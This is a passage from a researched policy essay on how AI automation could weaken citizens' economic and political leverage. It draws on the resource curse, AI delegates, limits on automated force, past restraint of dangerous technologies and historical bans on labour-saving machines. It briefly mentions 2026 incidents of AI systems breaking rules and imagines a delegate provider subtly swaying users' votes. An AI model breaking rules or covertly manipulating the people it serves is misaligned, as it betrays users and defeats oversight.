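They argue that a ruler who lives on oil money gains little from good schools or fair courts, because he doesn't need productive citizens to pay tax. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and their customers would have the same weak incentive to provide them. For example, parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have little financial reason to fund schools, and parents without work could not pay the teachers themselves.

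Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people in its army and ministries, but AI could do those jobs too. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to develop their people's skills, because oil eventually runs out and AI does not. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might also fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI.

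Dean Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" to describe written rights that nothing else supports, and warns that people could be losing power even while they still vote.

Pensioners produce little that the state can tax, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. So tax revenue isn't the only thing that motivates politicians. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to retire one day, and they vote in countries whose governments still need human police and soldiers. Their example shows that votes can protect people who don't work, as long as rulers have to respect election results.

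### What oil states show

Rentier states, which are funded mainly by resource income instead of taxes on their people's work, are the closest real test of this objection. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in government spending. He can also buy support or pay for a larger police force. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

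Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagree. They object that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, such as their history before anyone found oil, so comparing them can mislead. They used data from 1800 to 2006 and statistical methods that in effect compare each country with its own past. According to Andersen and Ross, who wrote a reply, they found no evidence of a resource curse. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have even been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to research cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*

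Researchers may disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Oil could help a dictator survive without making an established democracy less free. It may also have strengthened rulers mainly after prices rose sharply in the 1970s, in which case data going back to 1800 would partly hide the effect. On balance, the evidence gives good reason to worry about people in dictatorships, but much weaker reason to expect that a new source of revenue would destroy a healthy democracy.

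Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two dictators can treat people they don't need. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that rulers are more generous when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine point out that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

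Norway has done much better. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, enough for an account that pays each person $12,000 a year at 4%. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway also gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Norwegians still staff its companies, ministries and army. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall well while it still needs its people, which is easier than doing so when it no longer needs them.

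Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans lost this money even though they could vote and their work was still needed. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would want the constitution to protect the payment as well as the fund.

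### AI delegates and wider access

An AI delegate would act for one person. It might explain how a proposed law would affect her, invest her savings, argue with a government office for her, or warn her that shareholders had lost control of a company she part-owned.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, includes delegates among his preferred remedies in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He spent about an hour and a half on his proposals and calls them quick guesses. He doubts several of the usual remedies. Drago and Laine want more technology that makes people productive, so that institutions keep needing them. Greenblatt replies that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, and that faster progress may also bring full automation closer. He thinks free, downloadable models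 would struggle to compete with big companies' models and could help people make bioweapons. Redistribution and stronger democracy seem good to him, but he expects work on them now to achieve less for the effort than work on the remedies he prefers.

Greenblatt's most original proposal is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, with safeguards against misuse. Several firms could then build competing AI delegates on one company's model, just as several web browsers already run on the same underlying software. A customer could choose the delegate she trusted most, and the company that made the model would still be paid. Greenblatt also wants companies to release models often, so that the public does not fall far behind the people inside AI companies.

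Rudolf Laine welcomed interoperability and said he and Luke Drago had also proposed AI loyal to individual users. But he disputed the claim that full automation is nearly inevitable. He thinks the race towards autonomous AI is about half due to culture and choice, so other designs could still win. The American payroll data give some support for building tools that assist workers, but they don't show that such tools will stay competitive once AI can do a whole job alone.

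Other commenters attacked the idea of delegates. One argued that while AI is weak, companies and governments with skilled staff will use it better than ordinary people can, and that ordinary people may have already lost by the time AI is strong enough to make up for this. The same commenter expected governments to require delegates to put obedience to the law first, and then to rewrite the law. Another reader replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that rival factions would stop one another from capturing the system. That seems right in a country with real political competition, but it offers little reassurance elsewhere.

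Delegates could also be badly outnumbered. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. But if a tax office ran 1,000 copies of a model on a case and the taxpayer could afford only one, the contest would be unfair even though their models were equally capable. A right to capable AI would have to cover computing time as well.

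The most serious objection to delegates is that they need something to bargain with. A delegate can help a person use her vote, savings or legal rights more effectively, but it can do little for someone who has none of these. Delegates would therefore work best alongside election protections and capital accounts, which give people something to invest.

Ball warns against giving everyone unlimited access to AI, because one malicious person could then harm thousands or millions of others. He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest. Interoperability with safeguards fits that aim better than releasing every model to the public.

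### Elections and the use of force

Democratic procedures may be too slow to supervise a government that uses AI. If officials can draft a rule with AI in the morning and apply it to everyone by evening, a legislature that needs a year to respond offers little protection. AI could help legislators read bills and check how agencies apply the law. A simpler remedy is to end government uses of AI by default if the legislature does not act. For example, permission for a new use could expire after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it.

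AI could also make government more representative. Pollsters ask a few thousand people to choose between prepared answers, whereas AI could interview a hundred thousand people at length and report what they wanted and why. Politicians could still ignore the report, so a stronger version would give it legal force. For instance, if 5% of voters objected to a measure through their delegates, parliament might have to hold a public vote on it.

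Whoever makes the delegates could then become very powerful. Suppose one company supplied them to 60% of voters and subtly persuaded one in 20 of those users to switch from one candidate to the other. That would move 3% of all voters and change the margin by six percentage points. Voters should therefore confirm important choices themselves and be able to change delegates easily, which is another argument for interoperability.

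All of this assumes that rulers accept the result of a vote. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, including in law enforcement, because trained people are more likely than machines to object to an illegal order. For weapons used against foreign enemies, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel could control an off switch, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to courts and other legitimate authorities. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance.

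An off switch is useful only if someone can reach it in time and the government has not disabled it. It might be better to build automated weapons that stop working unless a court renews their authorisation, which would be similar to the expiring licences proposed for AI chips. A government planning a coup would then need the court's active help. But an enemy could paralyse the country's defences by attacking the court or blocking its signal, so this design suits equipment kept at home better than weapons at the front.

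### What has to come first

A government can introduce some of these measures after people begin to lose their jobs, but others depend on leverage that people may no longer have by then.

| Measure | When it has to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated police and armies | Before governments automate them | A ruler who no longer needs human police has little reason to bring them back |
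| Capital accounts and public shares in AI | Well before large job losses | They take decades to grow, and owners will resist sharing more as the shares become more valuable |
| Constitutional right to an income | While workers can still strike | Later, people would have to ask for it with nothing to offer |
| AI delegates and interoperability | Before officials and companies have much better AI than the public | People with weaker AI are easier to outmanoeuvre |
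| Full basic income | As work disappears | The right can come first and the amount can rise later |
| Wage insurance and retention credits | As job losses begin | They work only while there are jobs to keep or move to |

Research on the resource curse supports acting early. Wiens (2013) uses a formal model to argue that resource wealth may itself keep bad institutions in place, so a country can't simply reform them after the wealth arrives, because the people who would have to approve the reform live on that money. Norway avoided this problem because it had good institutions before it had resource wealth.

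Anthropic's method of waiting to act until unemployment reaches a threshold is reasonable for income support but wrong for protecting political power. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Anthropic's framework cites, models a case in which wages rise and then collapse as automation nears completion. Unemployment might therefore reach the threshold only when people had little leverage left. A government could also automate its police while unemployment was still 5%.

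Limits on automated force look like the most urgent measure, because every other protection on the list depends on a government that obeys courts and elections. They should also be among the easiest to adopt now, while police forces still consist almost entirely of people. An ordinary law could set these limits fairly quickly, but the next legislature could repeal it. A US constitutional amendment would be stronger protection, but it needs the approval of two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states, so supporters would have to start campaigning long before most voters have lost anything.

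## Have governments restrained other dangerous technologies?

Limiting AI would require governments to give up something useful before it has done much harm. They have done this with other technologies, sometimes for decades. Success has depended mainly on how much they wanted the technology, whether they had an alternative, and whether others could detect cheating.

| Technology | Who stood to gain from it | How visible violations are | Alternatives | Period of restraint | What ended or weakened it |
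|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (spread to new states) | States that feared attack | Tests are obvious, secret programmes are not | Protection by a nuclear ally | Since 1968 | North Korea's withdrawal, doubts about allies |
| Biological weapons | Armies | Hardly visible | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975 | A secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Armies, rulers facing revolt | Visible after an attack | Conventional weapons | Since 1997 | Syria's attacks |
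| CFCs | Chemical companies | Visible in air samples | New coolants | Since 1987 | Illegal production in China, since reduced |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, later drug companies | Hardly visible | Few | 1974–1976, then looser rules | Evidence that the danger was small |
| Gain-of-function research | Virologists | Visible in funded projects | Safer experiments | 2014–2017 | A new review process |
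| Human cloning and embryo editing | Clinics, ambitious scientists | Hidden until someone announces a birth | IVF, embryo screening | Since the late 1990s | He Jiankui's experiment |
| Nuclear power | Electricity companies | Obvious | Coal, gas, renewables | Since about 1970 in some countries | Demand for clean electricity |
| Supersonic airliners | Airlines, rich travellers | Obvious | Ordinary jets | Since 1973 over American land | A 2025 order to lift the ban |

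### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

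Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than John F. Kennedy warned of. In a 1960 debate, he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, he could imagine 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012).

That comparison makes the restraint look more impressive than it was, because Kennedy was warning of a danger and his own intelligence agencies were less alarmed. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) forecast no widespread proliferation within ten years. A fairer test is the list that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave him, which is described in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004). McNamara thought eight more states might acquire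 nuclear weapons by 1973, but only China and probably Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built any.

Many countries could afford nuclear weapons but didn't much want them. American analysts estimated in 1963 that the capacity to make two bombs a year would cost no more than $180 million, according to the National Security Archive. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rated the motivation of Italy, Norway and Canada as low or very low, and some of the other countries could rely on American protection.

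Policy also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, a US Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". President Johnson made non-proliferation a priority, and Lavoy credits this with slowing the spread considerably. A 1985 intelligence memorandum that he discusses gives more weight to countries' weak incentives to build the weapons, though it also credits the superpowers with making nuclear programmes more costly. Both explanations are probably right, but if most of the restraint came from a lack of interest, it would be a poor guide to AI.

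Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and opened its declared sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but inspectors learned of its large secret enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work had taken place at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. A state can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

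The nuclear powers have been less willing to restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals only after each had built thousands of warheads, and the last of those limits, New START, expired in February 2026. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the worldwide total at 12,187 warheads and predicts that the long decline in their number will reverse. It also reports that Germany and other European countries want French and British protection in addition to America's. If they came to doubt all such protection, they would have a stronger reason to build their own bombs.

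### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

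This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. In the earlier example, a project of 100 people had an 87% chance of exposure within a year, but a much larger Soviet programme kept most of its secrets for well over a decade.

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. The decision was much easier because it already had a better weapon, the nuclear bomb, and it had little wish to encourage a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy.

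The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who by 2023 had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the entire stockpile that members had declared. Armies could accept giving up gas because they had other weapons and gas is not very effective against soldiers with masks. A ruler fighting rebels and civilians without masks has more to gain from using it. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up its declared stockpile, but its government later used sarin and chlorine against its own people.

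*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules backed by inspections. The treaties are good precedents for checking what a state has declared, but Iraq and Syria show that finding hidden activity is much harder.

### Protecting the ozone layer

CFCs were cheap, useful chemicals for refrigerators and spray cans. Their normal use gradually damaged the ozone layer, without any accident or intent to harm. In this respect, they resemble AI that replaces workers more closely than any weapon does.

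Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to phase them out. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the agreement covers. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out expensive, and rich members helped poorer ones pay to switch.

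Cheating was also easy to detect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan later helped them trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. Secret AI training runs can't be detected by sampling the air in a neighbouring country.

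The AI equivalent of DuPont's new coolants would be products that assist workers and earn developers as much as products that replace workers. Developers would then lose little from a rule against replacing workers. But an employer who wants to cut its wage bill would immediately notice the difference between the two kinds of AI, unlike a refrigerator's owner, who hardly notices which coolant it uses.

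### Research that scientists postponed

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes that cause cancer. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health made these precautions a condition of its funding in June 1976, while still forbidding the riskiest experiments. It relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

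The pause worked partly because it was short, scientists knew how they could resume, and little money was yet at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded only in 1976. A year later, a University of California team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a DNA carrier that officials had not yet certified.

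Governments can also withhold money. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or deadly in order to study it. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review process, and President Trump ordered another pause in 2025. Withholding funding works well in a field that depends on public grants, but AI companies pay for frontier research themselves. A government would have to restrict something else they need, such as chips.

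Human cloning has met more lasting resistance. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and nobody has proved that a cloned baby exists. Few people have a strong reason to want one, since infertile couples can use IVF.

Editing an embryo's genes, which changes what its descendants inherit, is more tempting. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, and several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but nobody stopped him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Almost all scientists condemned the experiment and no one is known to have repeated it, although American start-ups have begun raising money to research embryo editing. The norm survived one violation,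 but a similar norm would give little protection against a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone broke the rule.

### Technologies slowed by cost and regulation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

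Some countries have given up a great deal by restricting nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the loss at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Italy banned nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* claims that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build, but this probably overstates the effect of regulation, since poor construction management also raised costs.

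Restricting the use of nuclear power slowed its development. New technologies usually get cheaper by a fairly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, five doublings cut it by about 67%, but two cut it by only 36%. With fewer plants to learn from, nuclear companies had less chance to make reactors cheaper or safer, so they found it harder to win customers and public trust.

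Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service because of high fuel costs and the few routes left to it. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

By the same logic, a rule against replacing workers with AI might slow AI research by removing one of AI's most profitable uses. AI Impacts, however, is very uncertain whether limits on deployment would hinder dangerous AI much. Concorde had only one use, but an AI company barred from selling replacements for bookkeepers could still sell software for programming or drug design.

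In its other two cases, scientists and ethics boards prevented work that could have been very valuable. One case is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but scientists' disapproval held back even research on it. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. A taboo like this is plausible only while a field is small, and AI research already employs far too many people for one to hold.

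Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner, but researchers ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed for approving harmful things but get little credit for approving good ones, so they tend to refuse. An AI agency with the same incentives might be stricter than its founders intended. That would help slow AI, but people would wait longer for useful systems.

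### Which cases are missing

Governments may have restrained dangerous technologies more often than people realise. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people forget the weapons that governments abandoned. Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many still need investigation.

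Some technologies on such lists were never very attractive. Maas includes electric cars, which lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because, he says, buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Short range and slow charging seem a better explanation. He also includes projects that were stopped by bureaucratic infighting, such as an early Soviet version of the internet. These cases show that a technology isn't inevitable, but they don't show that a government can give up something it badly wants.

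The two biases can be large. Suppose governments consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 70 and abandon 30. If people remember all 70 but only six of the 30, governments seem to have abandoned about 8% of them, not 30%. But if 20 of the 30 would never have worked or paid for themselves, governments gave up only ten of the 80 worthwhile technologies, or about 13%.

Maas concludes that states have restrained themselves more often than one would expect from their rational interests. He may be right, but his list can't show this without a better account of what each state thought it was giving up. AI Impacts uses a stricter definition but has a similar problem. It says the biggest reason to doubt its cases is that nobody may have been able to profit from the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for example, benefits everyone but earns an electricity company nothing.

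### How AI compares

AI is easier to control than many of these technologies in one important respect, because its most advanced chips come mostly from one company, whereas many countries can mine uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds parallels between chips and nuclear material, but chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find.

A limit on nuclear material also stays useful for longer than a limit on computing power. The nuclear agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, a figure that has hardly needed to change in decades. If bomb designers had learned to use a third as much plutonium each year, matching the threefold yearly gain cited earlier for AI, about 33 grams would be enough after five years.

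Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. South Africa could show inspectors that its bombs were gone, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that nobody could verify the deletion of a dangerous AI model, because someone might have kept a copy. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping others from copying it. If so, governments should impose limits before developers train a dangerous model.

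It is also harder to check what AI can do. American inspectors once measured neutrons from Soviet warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system is harmless.

The profits from AI make restraint less likely. Governments paid for the first nuclear weapons and couldn't sell them to consumers, whereas private companies build AI because they expect to make money. A reader's reply to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. AI has also had profitable uses at nearly every stage of its development, and Maas finds that states gave up technologies more easily when development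 was long and uncertain and offered no such uses along the way.

Because AI has so many uses, a ban on the technology itself would mean giving up far more than a ban on nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution by banning toxic chemicals only for certain purposes. A factory may make chlorine to purify water but not to fill shells. A law could likewise allow a language model in a hospital but forbid its use in running a police force. However, the model's owner could switch between those uses much faster than a factory could start making shells.

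States would also have less time to respond to cheating on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 strategic warheads, so 50 hidden ones would have changed the balance by about 3%. A secret AI project might improve its own research and pull further ahead every month. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a mutual AI pause holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol, and a delay that long would probably be far too slow for AI.

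Most earlier restraint followed a vivid warning, such as Hiroshima or the ozone hole. The AI incidents of 2026 have led companies to pause but have not yet produced a binding limit on development. Those incidents involved systems that broke rules, so a strong public reaction to another such incident might lead to better security without helping workers.

In one way, obsolescence should be easier to prevent than a catastrophe. A single hidden bomb or uncontrolled AI system could be disastrous, but one company that secretly replaced its staff with AI would hardly affect a country's dependence on its people. A rule that 90% of employers obeyed could still protect most jobs, as long as the rest didn't use their lower costs to drive those employers out of business.

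## Has anyone stopped machines from replacing workers?

In the seventeenth century, governments across Europe banned the ribbon loom, which threatened jobs, but the bans gradually failed because competitors kept using it. The loom made up to 16 or 20 ribbons at once, while a weaver at an ordinary loom made one, and some versions could be run by a boy who knew nothing about weaving.

### Bans and legends

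Magistrates in Leiden banned the ribbon loom around 1620, after weavers rioted. The Dutch States General restricted it nationwide in 1623 and relaxed the rules in 1661. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and a successor renewed the ban in 1719, presumably because people were ignoring it.

Ribbons were easy to smuggle, and when the Spanish Netherlands banned the ribbon loom in 1664, its government complained that traders were secretly importing machine-made goods from the towns of Vianen and Culemborg. Basel's weavers began using the loom around 1670 and gained an edge over their French competitors, according to the Historisches Museum Basel. Saxony banned the loom in 1720 but legalised it in 1765, after other German states had done so. It then paid weavers a bonus of 50 thalers for each large silk loom they set up.

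The bans may have protected some weavers for decades, but nobody counted how many. Not every guild fought every machine. *Craft Guilds and Technological Change* (2009), a study of this loom, accepts that guilds sometimes opposed new technology but calls the point "easily overgeneralised".

One famous story about rulers who stopped a machine is much less certain. An Italian book of 1636 reports, on hearsay from one man, that some fifty years earlier the council of Danzig suppressed the ribbon loom and had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned.

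Queen Elizabeth I supposedly refused William Lee a patent for his stocking-knitting machine in 1589, saying it would make beggars of her poor subjects. The World Bank repeated this story in 2019. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces the queen's words to an 1831 book by Gravenor Henson, a trade unionist who wanted the government to regulate the industry. Henson relied on old stocking-makers who had started work more than a century after the supposed refusal. The earliest document that mentions Lee is a partnership agreement from June 1600, according to Costume Historian (2024).

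Even in Henson's version, the queen didn't ban the machine. She refused to give Lee money or a monopoly, at a time when Parliament was angry about royal monopolies. She also said she might have granted a patent for silk stockings. Lee took his machine to France and died there in 1610. His knitting frames soon came into wide use in London and Nottinghamshire anyway (Science Museum Group, *William Lee*), so his case is a poor example of a ruler saving jobs.

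### The Luddites and the technology trap

By 1811, thousands of families in Nottinghamshire made their living on stocking frames descended from Lee's, and some of these workers became the first Luddites. They mostly broke the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy stockings. They were not trying to get rid of the frame itself, which was by then two centuries old. The nineteenth-century historian William Felkin described frame-breaking as a way to intimidate employers and dated it back to about 1710, according to History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*. In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked new shearing machines that did replace them.

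The government sided with the employers, and the shearing machines stayed. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and a court in York had 17 men hanged the following January. Hobsbawm points out in *The machine breakers* that the 12,000 troops sent against the Luddites greatly outnumbered the army that Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in southern England in 1830 had more success. Threshing by hand had been the main winter work in many villages. The courts transported nearly 500 of the workers to Australia, but many farmers did without the machines for years afterwards. Labour was cheap enough that farmers lost little by going back to hand threshing, and violence worked best where the machines were least profitable.

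The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey offers a broader explanation for these different outcomes. In Aviva Investors' interview *The Technology Trap* (2019), he says that ruling classes often blocked or banned new technology before the Industrial Revolution because they had little to gain from machines that replaced workers and feared that the workers would revolt. He calls this long period the "technology trap", which is also the title of his book. As late as the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria stopped the building of new factories in Vienna, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*.

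Tech-Human's *The Technology Trap* summarises Frey's argument that Britain escaped the trap because its government came to see mechanised factories as critical to the country's position in trade. The merchants and mill-owners who profited from the factories also had far more political power than the people who lost work.

Saxony's change of policy fits this account well. But Basel had been competing with the new looms for almost a century before Saxony gave in, so trade rivalry alone doesn't explain when a ban ends. The winners' power seems at least as important.

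If Frey is right, governments today are likely to side with the companies that build and use AI. The United States and China see AI as central to their rivalry, and the people who gain most from it are rich and well connected. Fear of unrest would be the main pressure on governments to side with workers instead, and automated police would reduce that fear.

### What unions and legislatures have won since 1960

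Modern attempts to protect workers have usually produced a bargain, in which employers may use some machines if they meet certain conditions.

| Case | What workers got | Duration | Who paid | What happened to the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks | Early retirement money, guaranteed pay | 1960–1966 | Employers, from their savings | Fell about 10% in the 1960s |
| East Coast docks | No full automation, staffing for new machines | Until September 2030 | Shipping companies and their customers | Too early to tell |
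| Hollywood writers | AI can't count as a writer, minimum staffing | 2023 to May 2026 | Studios | Fell sharply, mainly for other reasons |
| Hollywood actors | Consent and pay for digital copies | 2023 to June 2026 | Studios | No clear effect yet |
| Petrol attendants, New Jersey | Ban on self-service | Since 1949 | Drivers | Attendants still work there |
| Petrol attendants, Oregon | Ban on self-service | 1951–2023 | Drivers | Law still requires some attendants |

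The West Coast agreement is the best documented. Dockworkers had won rules that limited the size of loads and made employers hire more men than a job needed. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up most of these rules and let employers bring in labour-saving machines. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million.

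Part of the fund paid for early retirement and death benefits. The rest guaranteed dockworkers a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their hours, but not if trade declined. Only men who were already fully registered qualified. The agreement also discouraged strikes, because employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke its terms.

Employers saved about $200 million from the deal by 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, so the fund cost them about one dollar for every seven they saved. Trade had grown, and $13 million was left in the fund at the end, which the union took as bonuses of $1,200 a man. The guarantee lapsed just before shipping containers replaced far more workers. A dock strike that began in 1971 became the country's longest up to then.

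Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered dockworkers fell from 16,002 to 14,381 on the West Coast and from 27,998 to 18,197, or 35%, on the East and Gulf coasts, according to the shipping journal AJOT. The agreement doesn't explain all of the difference, because the big Pacific ports were among those that gained the most from containers. East Coast dockworkers also had protection. *Labor at the Ports* (2005) describes how they won a guaranteed annual income after a 1964 strike over automation. That income supported them while their jobs disappeared.

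The West Coast union made a similar deal in 2002. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reported that employers could introduce more labour-saving technology and every unionised dockworker would have a job until retirement. Wages had risen dramatically since 1960, while containers had eliminated thousands of union jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. Existing members kept their jobs and shared the gains, but fewer new workers could join them.

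About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024. The union's president wanted a complete ban on automation. The six-year contract that members ratified in February 2025 raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour and forbids equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may still install partly automated machines, such as cranes that a person supervises, if they agree on staffing with the union. Shortly before taking office, Donald Trump publicly backed the dockworkers and complained that the shipping companies were foreign. He has been much less sympathetic to limits on American AI companies, as one would expect from Frey's argument.

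Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and its actors for 118. Under the writers' new contract, a studio could not treat AI as a writer, so it couldn't give someone an AI-generated draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract also required many television series to employ three to six writers, depending on the number of episodes. Actors won the right to refuse a digital copy of themselves, and to be paid for the days they would have worked if a studio used one. They had weaker protection against wholly artificial performers, because a studio only had to notify their union and give it a chance to bargain.

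Television writing jobs then fell by 42% in one season, according to the Writers Guild. The strike and cuts in studio spending probably explain most of the decline. The terms on AI could stop a studio from replacing a writer on a show, but they couldn't make the studio produce the show. Both contracts expired within three years, while AI was improving quickly.

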